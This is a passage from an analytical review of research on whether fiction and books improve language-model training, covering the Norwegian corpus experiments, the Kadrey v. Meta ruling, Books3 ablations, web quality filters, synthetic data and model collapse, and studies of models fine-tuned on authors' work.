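| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
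| Summarization | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 | 440.4 |

The overall ranking depends heavily on how much weight is given to Norwegian language, where the tests cover commas, grammar corrections and idioms. Fiction beat nonfiction on reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. Nonfiction still finished 19 points ahead in total, mainly because of its scores on Norwegian language and on fairness and truthfulness, which includes questions about common misconceptions. Newspapers owe their lead to Norwegian language and translation, and would be slightly behind the base model without them.

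Fiction may not be what lowered the score. The base model had stopped training 10,000 steps earlier, so a fair comparison needs a control that received the same extra steps on the base data, and the study's 17 models don't include one. Without that control, nobody can separate the effect of fiction from the effect of switching a model from a broad mixture to a single kind of text. The switch itself probably lowered scores somewhat, because all nine sub-corpora, including newspapers and nonfiction, reduced performance on reading comprehension and summarization.

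Comparisons among the nine are more reliable, since each model had the same amount of extra training. But the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the nonfiction collection had 12.4 billion, so in the same number of steps the model went through the fiction more than twice as often. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the total combines different kinds of scores. I don't think a 1.4% drop is good evidence that fiction makes a model worse.

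The fiction model did have the highest score for variation and readability, 7.83% above the base model. The score is based on repetition, sentence length and the number of long words, so a dull story in varied words can score as well as an inventive one. The gain may also not last, because the score fell in all four models that the team trained further to follow instructions. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise reports that post-training reduces the variety of theme, feeling and style in the fiction models write.

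### Why the differences shrank in other models

The team also trained Mistral 7B, an existing model built mainly on English text, on each dataset. The extended dataset gave an advantage of only 0.6%, compared with 6.7% for models trained from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that adding more helped less, or that its training data already included similar material, possibly books.

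If the amount of text is what matters, a developer with enough web pages could do without the books. If Mistral 7B had already trained on books, both versions benefited from them, and the small gap between the versions doesn't measure the value of books. Mistral has not disclosed exactly what the model trained on, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The team calls the lack of a fully documented starting model a notable flaw in the design.

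Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap. Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 sample tasks with answers, and after training on these, the extended model led the base model by 2.9%. The base model improved most in translation and Norwegian language, the same two skills that newspapers had helped most. Its total rose to 445.4, slightly higher than after training on 9 billion words of newspapers, so a few thousand worked examples can evidently replace a very large amount of text, at least on these tests. Perhaps much of the benefit of newspapers came from making the model better at giving answers in the form the tests required.

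Adding or removing novels would presumably change scores like these even less for a commercial assistant, which gets far more of both kinds of training. The same may not be true of abilities the tests don't measure.

### Tests of plot and interpretation

None of the 28 tasks required a model to follow a plot, interpret a passage of literature or write a story. The summarization test, for instance, used news articles. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for new benchmarks of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language. Hershcovich and colleagues conclude that the study does not settle what fiction contributes to cultural interpretation.

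They propose four kinds of task, which their example from Blixen's "The Supper at Elsinore" can illustrate. The narrator likens the arrival of an old woman, Madam Bæk, to entering the new Jerusalem, then describes ordinary streets without the gold and precious stones of the biblical city.

- **Identify the reference.** The model has to trace the phrase to chapter 21 of Revelation and justify the connection.
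- **Interpret its use.** It has to explain what the comparison adds to the portrait of Madam Bæk, given how plain the streets are.
- **Compare readings.** It has to support both the reading about her approaching death and the comic one, and explain how each copes with details that favour the other.
- **Revise after criticism.** Suppose the model had assumed that Madam Bæk makes the comparison herself. When a scholar points out that the narrator makes it, the model should change the claims that depended on the mistake and keep the rest.

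The last task is hard to score because a model that learns from scholars' feedback might learn to sound cautious while still making unsupported claims, or to abandon a good reading whenever somebody objects. So Hershcovich and colleagues want experts to check whether the model can also defend a sound claim. They would run the same tasks with only the passage, with the whole story, and with sources the model can look up, because a later scene may change how the passage should be read.

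They also propose training experiments, so far without results, that would compare older fiction, contemporary fiction, general text and scholarly commentary while controlling the amount of training. The comparison would test whether a model needs the novels, the criticism or both.

Even a good test of plot might have found no effect in the Norwegian models, because they were trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, only a few pages of a book. A model trained on such short pieces of a novel can learn how a conversation goes, but it can't learn to connect a lie in the second chapter with its discovery in the twentieth.

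### Why developers want books

Developers often say they want books partly because they are long. Some of the best evidence of their thinking comes from *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors, most of them known for fiction, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which the company had downloaded from unauthorised online libraries.

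One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent", because they keep one style and a coherent structure over hundreds of pages. This is supposed to help a model use a larger context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Books are also better written on average than web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, supplied about two thirds of the data for the first two versions of Llama, but Meta's staff kept asking for more books. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the company later gave up on licensing and used the unauthorised copies.

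Meta's engineers clearly believed that training on books helped, but their belief isn't evidence that it did. In October 2022 Meta downloaded one of the libraries to test whether its contents were worth training on, and the ruling gives no figures from that test. It does refer to "plenty of evidence" that training on books makes models more creative and better at writing long texts, but both sides had reasons to say so. The authors wanted to show that their books had a market as training data, and Meta had to justify copying them whole.

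Meta argued that it had used only "functional elements" of books, meaning statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that people express their ideas through word choice and word order, so those statistics are the product of creative expression. It said that Google's searchable database of scanned books would work equally well if the books were gibberish, but a language model would not. This is a good argument that coherent human writing matters, but it applies to a well-written history of Norway as much as to a novel.

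Two days earlier, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another case in the same court, had compared the use of books to "training schoolchildren to write well". The judge in *Kadrey* rejected the comparison, chiefly because a schoolchild can't generate countless competing books. He also observed that a model doesn't take in a book the way a person does. Neither point shows how much a model gains from training on books.

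Companies have meanwhile kept looking for books. In *AI Companies Are Pulping Our Humanity*, Simon (2026) objects to companies, including Anthropic, buying out-of-print books in bulk, cutting off their spines, scanning the pages and pulping them. One supplier, which sells between a thousand and a million volumes at a time, advertises that writing from before 2022 contains no AI text. A buyer who wants books for that reason has no need to prefer fiction, because old cookbooks are equally free of AI text.

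### Training with and without Books3

Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, was one of the sources for the early Llama models. It disappeared from the web after infringement complaints, so researchers who wanted to repeat earlier experiments had to leave it out. In *Stacked from One*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the opportunity to compare models trained with and without Books3.

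All the models began as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which can normally handle about 4,000 tokens, and were then trained further to work with longer texts. One method for this, YaRN, changes how the model encodes the position of each token. Yen, Gao and Chen (2024) introduced another, CEPE, in *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding*. It feeds the earlier part of a long text in separate chunks through a small additional model, and the main model draws on the results. The table gives each version's perplexity on three kinds of text, after extra training with and without Books3.

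| Test text | Method | 4,000 tokens: with, without | 32,000 tokens: with, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books (PG19) | YaRN | 6.15, 6.83 (+11%) | 6.32, 7.14 (+13%) |
| Old books (PG19) | CEPE | 6.60, 6.69 (+1%) | 6.66, 6.80 (+2%) |
| Scientific papers | YaRN | 3.13, 3.46 (+11%) | 2.34, 2.57 (+10%) |
| Scientific papers | CEPE | 2.86, 3.03 (+6%) | 2.34, 2.51 (+7%) |
| Mathematical text | YaRN | 2.70, 2.85 (+6%) | 2.41, 2.63 (+9%) |
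| Mathematical text | CEPE | 2.22, 2.38 (+7%) | 2.26, 2.45 (+8%) |

Every figure is worse without Books3. If books help because they are long, the gap should widen as the test text gets longer. It widens in five of the six rows, but only by one to three percentage points. With CEPE at 128,000 tokens, the gap on scientific papers shrinks to about 2%. So the table only weakly supports the theory that Meta's witness put forward.

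Another odd result is that removing the Books3 book collection harmed CEPE's predictions of science and mathematics more than its predictions of old books. This may be partly because the training mixture still contained other books. The rerun may also explain part of the difference, because Han and colleagues got the figures without Books3 by rerunning CEPE from its public code, and a rerun can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the data.

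The comparison also can't show what a model would be like without Books3, because Llama 2 had already trained on it. At most, it measures the value of repeating such books in the extra training. A model that had never trained on them might perform worse, or it might have learned the same things from other text.

Han and colleagues suspect that Books3 helps because expert writers produce well-structured prose with little noise. They may be right, but their explanation doesn't depend on the books being stories. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that only about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in Llama's training data were fiction. If Books3 does improve a model, much of the improvement could come from nonfiction. The Norwegian results, despite their faults, also suggest this.

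## How training data is selected for quality, and whether synthetic text can replace human work

Developers use programs to filter training text for quality because people can't read trillions of words. A story or poem on the web must pass several of these filters before a model trains on it, and their designers mostly had other kinds of pages in mind.

### From web page to training text

The company Hugging Face has published an unusually full account of one such pipeline. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and extracted the main text of each page, leaving out menus and other clutter. They then removed pages from blocklisted adult sites, pages that weren't in English, and pages full of repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

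The team next looked for duplicates by comparing the five-word sequences in each page. If two pages share a fraction s of these sequences, the program catches them with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at s = 0.75 and 98.8% at s = 0.85. Removing copies across all the snapshots hardly helped, though the team had expected it to. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the nine tenths they removed, with more advertising and more lists of keywords. Text that stays online for years is evidently often better than text that appears once. The team instead removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.

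Some simple rules about lines then cut the collection to 15 trillion tokens. Among other things, the team dropped a page if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters were in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. These rules catch menus and product lists well, but a lot of verse fits them too. Every line of William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" is shorter than 30 characters, so a page with little else on it would fail if the extraction kept the line breaks. A song with a recurring chorus would fail the repetition rule. Penedo and colleagues chose the rules because they raised benchmark scores by about 1%, and gave no figure for how much poetry the rules removed.

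### How an educational filter treats a story

For a smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu, the team added a quality classifier that scored each document. They had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, because running Llama 3 on every page would have cost too much. They kept pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

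Llama awarded points by a fixed scheme. A page earns its third point if it "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula", and a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions. In Chekhov's story "Misery", a cab driver tries to tell his passengers about his son's death, and none of them will listen. A teacher might well use the story in class, but it introduces no key concepts, so it would earn only one or two points if the scheme were read literally. A study guide to "Misery" with a summary, a list of themes and some questions could easily earn four.

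Penedo and colleagues published no scores for individual stories or poems, but *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and format and measured what different filters kept. Its "creative writing" format covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and lyrics. Its "literature" topic is mostly writing about literature, along with linguistics and philosophy. FineWeb-Edu's filter reduced creative writing from 1.9% of the text to 1.3% and raised literature from 4.9% to 5.9%. This roughly matches what the scoring scheme suggests, which is that the filter keeps writing about literature, such as study guides, more readily than stories.

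FineWeb-Edu scores also depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information in them. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas, including books and literature. People who rated 100 pages by the same scheme gave scores 0.77 points lower than Llama's, but the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

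In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt an older kind of filter, which OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular news sites from random web pages. Although books were among its examples of good writing, its scores did not track literary acclaim, and it tended to disfavour Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. Among opinion pieces from American school newspapers, those containing "I" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower, other things being equal. Yet "you" was one of the words that BERT predicted better after training on novels.

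### The benchmark decides what counts as quality

Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark scores. Training a model on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which uses school science questions. But the filtered data also made the model worse at predicting books, with a perplexity of 24.0 instead of 22.1, and much worse at predicting Wikipedia's articles about arts and entertainment (19.0 instead of 13.7), though it was better on articles about the performing arts (13.3 instead of 14.3). If the team had judged the filter by how well a model predicts books, they would have concluded that it lowers quality.

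Wettig and colleagues show how much the best mix of training data depends on the test used to judge it. They trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of web pages and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. The table compares those mixtures with what the two quality filters kept.

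| Share of text (%) | Web sample | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

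Science text is excellent training data for one test but poor for the other. Creative writing and literature get a smaller share of the data when it is selected for either test, and the mixture selected for both tests also cuts the share of art and design pages by more than half. A model of about a billion parameters trained on that mixture averaged 54.6% over nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for unselected text and 54.2% for FineWeb-Edu.

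The last column of the table suggests that a model can take more than 5% of its training text from creative writing and still do well on these tests, which is evidence against treating stories as bad data. The DCLM filter, which learned to pick out text resembling a collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, nearly tripled the share of creative writing, and the model trained on its selection scored 55.1%. The added stories probably weren't the reason, because Wettig and colleagues got only 35% of the gain when they copied the filter's proportions but chose the pages at random.

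Of the nine benchmarks, Social IQa comes closest to testing what novels are supposed to teach, because its questions are about people's motives and reactions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 47.9% on it, compared with 49.9% for the model trained on unselected text and 50.7% for the one trained on text chosen by the DCLM filter. A two-point gap between single runs is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the concern that a model learns less about people when its training text is filtered for school knowledge.

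### Training on one register at a time

Linguists use the word "register" for a kind of text defined by its use, such as news, instructions or song lyrics. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of several web registers, using 100 billion tokens per model. They then averaged each model's accuracy over nine benchmarks much like Wettig's.

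| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| All registers, unselected | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertising | 39.3% |
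| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Lyrical (songs and poems) | 35.8% |

The model trained on songs and poems scored lower than those trained on advertisements or machine-translated text. There were only 20 billion tokens of songs and poems, so training repeated them about five times, but Myntti and colleagues doubt that repetition was to blame because the model was already weak after the first pass. They also point out that none of the benchmarks measures anything poetic. A model trained only on songs and poems will naturally fail a science exam, and no developer proposes to train one. It would be more useful to know how adding a few per cent of poetry to a mixture affects a model, but none of the study's mixtures contained any.

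The mixtures give some evidence about opinion and narrative. A blend of instructions, descriptions and pages that combine the two scored 46.6%. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study and better than FineWeb's 46.6%. Adding narrative as well lowered it to 47.2%.

That small drop is poor evidence against training on stories. "Narrative" here means mainly news and blogs, and because the total amount of text stayed fixed, adding it cut each of the other ingredients from a quarter of the text to a fifth. Each mixture also had only one training run. The model trained on narrative alone was among the better ones on Social IQa and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a pronoun refers to. Roland and So found something similar with novels, but here the gain came from everyday accounts of events rather than fiction. The model trained on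 opinion alone also did well on both tests. Since reviews and opinion blogs include a good deal of amateur criticism, opinion may be the closest category to creative work that clearly helped.

News was among the worst registers in this study but the best addition in the Norwegian one, where it ranked first because of the tests of Norwegian language and translation. The results may differ simply because the studies used different tests.

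### Defects in the sources

Creative sources have faults of their own, and the best documented are in BookCorpus, the collection of novels used to train the first GPT and BERT. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found only 7,185 different books among its 11,038 files, with some books present five times. They also found 98 empty files and 655 that fell short of the collection's 20,000-word minimum, which suggests that many of the short files had lost part of their text. Romance made up 26.1% of the books and the category called "literature" 3.0%. Vampire stories made up 5.4%, a much larger share than a reader of ordinary fiction would encounter.

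These faults come from how the collection was assembled. A developer can fix them by deleting duplicates and adding other genres, so they are not an argument against training on novels in general.

Text scanned from old books contains errors. A program that converts page images to text may read "modern" as "modem", or mistake the long s of eighteenth-century printing for an f. These errors are easy to count, but their effect on how well a large model understands a story is mostly assumed.

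Toxic content in fiction is also more often assumed than measured. Bandy and Vincent list problematic content only as a possible defect for others to investigate. Counting offensive words wouldn't measure it reliably, because a novelist can quote a bigot to expose him, and a word-by-word filter can't distinguish that from endorsement.

The fear that models will mistake fiction for fact has some experimental support, though from text unlike novels. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write about them as news stories, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. When they trained existing models further on text that included 5% of this material, the models became better at answering questions about the invented events. The models learned more from the varied documents than from plain lists of the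 same invented facts.

A model can absorb a falsehood from text that looks factual. A novel is usually recognizable as fiction, and the researchers avoided science fiction and fantasy. In the Norwegian study, further training on fiction lowered the score for fairness and truthfulness, but training on newspapers lowered it by the same amount.

### Stories and textbooks written by models

If good data means clean, varied and well-organised text, a developer could have a model write it. For *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. Without further instructions, a model writes much the same story again and again, so each request required three random words and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, about a tenth the size of BERT, learned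 from these stories to write fluent and mostly consistent ones of several paragraphs.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) describes a programming model trained on filtered code, plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, about 7 billion tokens in all. The model solved roughly half the problems in a standard Python test. Much larger models of the time did worse.

Both results show that a small amount of simple, tidy text can teach a model a narrow skill efficiently. They don't show that models can do without human stories, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which generated the synthetic text, had learned from human writing. TinyStories is more like a digest of human storytelling in a toddler's vocabulary, and it presumably leaves out most of what adults read novels for.

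Some benefits of pretraining don't depend on the text having human meaning. In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) pretrained small models on different kinds of text and then taught them tasks such as recognising palindromes and finding the median of a list. Models pretrained on 100,000 five-sentence stories learned these tasks better than models with no pretraining, but so did models pretrained on sentences with the words shuffled or on artificial languages. An improvement on tasks like these after training on fiction would therefore not be evidence that fiction in particular helps.

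### What repeated copying loses

A model that writes training data for its successor can only pass on what it happens to produce. Suppose a verse form appears on one page in 10,000, and each new model trains on 10,000 pages written by the one before. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the chance that the form is missing from the first batch is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. No later model can bring the form back once it is missing, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 84% after ten generations.

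*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes "model collapse", in which models get worse as each is trained on text generated by the one before. The researchers fine-tuned a language model of 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Predictions got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

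In practice developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), comparing a regime that replaces the data each time with one that adds new synthetic data to everything collected before. In a simple linear model they could calculate the result exactly. If E is the test error of the first model, then after n rounds:

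replacing the data: error = n × E

accumulating the data: error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original if the data is replaced, and about 1.55 times if it accumulates. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

This result is a good answer to the fear that models will degenerate into nonsense, but it is less reassuring about creative work. It concerns average error, and a rare verse form could fade without changing the average much. The language experiments also used TinyStories as their original data, so GPT models had written the "real" text that held off collapse. Keeping the original data can't restore anything that was missing from it.

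Later work found that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares human writing rephrased by a model with textbook-style text that a model writes from scratch. At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss on many kinds of writing. On this evidence, synthetic text works well when added to human text but poorly as a replacement for it.

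### Current practice

Recent training recipes, including K2-Horizon's, mostly combine human and synthetic text. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for small models, mixes web pages with synthetic textbooks and runs both through the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Web pages need a score above 2.75 in the first stage of training, but the textbooks need only 2.0. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring pages for their value in primary and grade school and tightening the standard as training proceeds, until only the top 35% remain. Any stories in the data probably appear mostly early in training, when the standard is looser.

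Developers also use rephrasing to save text that a filter would reject. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose makers take pages that score just below their educational standard and have a model rewrite them. This probably improves a badly organised explanation of photosynthesis, but it can damage a story, where much of the value is in the wording and in what the narrator holds back. "'How good of you to come,' said Anna, who had hoped the snow would stop him" might become "Anna welcomed a visitor whose arrival she had not wanted." The rewrite keeps the basic information but loses the contrast between what Anna says and what she thinks.

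Human and synthetic stories sometimes end up in the same training set. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) uses both old novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories. The developers took at most 200 samples from each Gutenberg book for variety, and deleted openings such as "Once upon a time" from the synthetic stories because they were so common. They wanted a capable model from little data, so they had no reason to train one model on the novels and another on the synthetic stories. Training separate models on human and synthetic stories written for adults, then asking each model what the characters want or hide, would come much closer to showing whether synthetic fiction can replace human fiction.

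## Training models to write from whole literary works

Pretraining mixes novels with trillions of words of other text, so the novels' effect is hard to isolate. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model on everything one author has published.

Someone who wants a passage in the style of the novelist Marilynne Robinson can paste twenty samples of her prose into a prompt. The model can imitate them, but its parameters stay the same, and so do its habits from post-training, such as politeness and a tendency to explain. Fine-tuning on all of Robinson's books changes the parameters, so the model writes differently even without samples in the prompt.

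*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared both methods with human experts. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, described what happens in each excerpt. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the original text, making a separate model for each author. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81, while the human writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length.

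### Blind comparisons with human imitators

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They chose which authors to imitate, earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline. For each of 50 authors, the writers and the prompted models received the same 20 sample passages, description of the author's style, and detailed summary of a passage to recreate in up to 450 words.

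The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. To assess quality, the judges picked the better-written excerpt. To assess style, they also saw the author's original passage and picked the closer imitation.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Expert readers chose the fine-tuned excerpt for style about 74% of the time, so its odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) were 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. The odds for the human excerpt were 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, although the fine-tuned excerpt won only about three comparisons for each one it lost.

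| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: machine wins | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: machine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

(The winning percentages for prompted models come from running the same arithmetic backwards.)

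The experts reversed their preference on both questions, but on quality their preference for the machine was modest. The 95% confidence interval for the quality odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the machine's writing between 52% and 63% of the time. General readers already preferred the prompted machine prose, though they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts.

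The result depends on just 30 machine-written passages, one from each fine-tuned model. The contest also wasn't entirely even, because GPT-4o edited those passages to fix grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, while the human writers got no copy-editing. The human writers may not have been especially good mimics either, since creative writing programmes mostly tell students to find their own voice.

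### Clichés and the writers' reasons

Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works by removing features typical of AI text, especially clichés. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as machine-like. After fine-tuning, this effect largely disappeared.

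Clichés explain less of this than the conclusion suggests. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and expert preferences before fine-tuning, and 1.3% afterwards. Including two other measures of style raised the figure before fine-tuning to only about 25%. A more direct test would have been to edit the clichés out of the prompted excerpts and ask the experts again.

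The amount of training text also made little difference. The researchers could use two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but across the 30 authors, reader preference was no stronger for models trained on more text. If fine-tuning taught a model how an author thinks, more books should presumably have helped, although the models for Murakami and three other authors got only one pass through the books, while the rest got three. The result fits better with the idea that a fairly small amount of literary prose stops a model writing like an assistant and lets it use what it learned in pretraining. Some of what it uses may be memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on novels can bring back book text that a model had memorised and that post-training had suppressed.

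*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study, examines the reasons that the 28 experts and 131 general readers gave for their preferences. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the model was prompted, and the machine's in 62% when it was fine-tuned. This isn't an independent replication, since it uses the same writers and task. Experts tended to discuss the narrator's point of view, what the characters were thinking, and particular images. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences were famously long.

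The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which excerpts AI had written. One admitted to looking "primarily for just readability". Another went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third valued writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a reader can't judge from a finished page. That writer also thought the sameness of AI prose was no different from what writing programmes encourage.

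Their distress is understandable, but it partly reflects how the interviews worked. Each writer received 15 pairs to review, and the machine's writing had won in all of them.

### From a preferred style to an understanding of people

Readers preferred the fine-tuned prose, but this doesn't show that the models had a better grasp of human thought, because the summaries in the prompts supplied most of the thinking. The Robinson task used a passage from the novel *Housekeeping* in which the narrator reflects that longing for a berry is almost the same as tasting it. One human writer began, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." The fine-tuned model began, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." An expert preferred the model's version, partly for its rhythm, but the idea in both versions came from Robinson, so the comparison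 tested how well each was phrased.

Phrasing requires some understanding. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that Robinson's effects come from sentence-by-sentence choices, such as when to move from an image to a reflection, which no summary can specify. One interviewed writer concluded that the machine "understands irony", at least at the level of the line. So the study is reasonable evidence that a model can learn to express a given thought the way a particular author would.

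This is poor evidence that the model could have come up with the thought. The researchers told readers to judge quality by coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and didn't ask whether a character's motives were convincing or whether the passage contained any insight. A 450-word excerpt also has no room for a plot. A harder test would be to give the model the first half of an unpublished novel, ask it to write the next scene without a summary to work from, and have readers judge whether the characters would behave that way.

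### Longer stories

Katherine Elkins, a literary scholar, explains why a good voice may not be enough for a novel. In a successful plot, events surprise the reader when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter in *Pride and Prejudice* shocks Elizabeth and changes the meaning of earlier scenes, because Jane Austen had planted signs that Wickham was evasive. A model that writes from beginning to end has to plant such signs before it writes the scene that depends on them.

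In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) recalls fine-tuning GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors' work. The fine-tuned models picked up distinctive voices, even Faulkner's, but couldn't keep a long story coherent. Both models are now very old, and Elkins cautions that a model's apparent limits may come from how people prompt it.

More recent models still plot differently from people. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Another model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time and whether the protagonist's choices bring about the ending. Using only the answers to questions that weren't about style, the researchers trained a classifier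 to tell human from machine stories. It scored 93.2% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

The machine stories tended to spell out their themes and follow a single tidy plot line, while the human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. Editing the style of the machine stories didn't help them pass as human, since the classifier still scored 93.9% on the edited versions. So the clichés that fine-tuning removes are probably a separate problem from the plots. But none of the five models had been fine-tuned on an author's work, so nobody knows whether training on whole novels would change the plots too.

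Russell and colleagues also found that human stories varied more, while those from all five models clustered together. Some of that difference is expected, because the human stories came from many authors and the machine stories from only five models.

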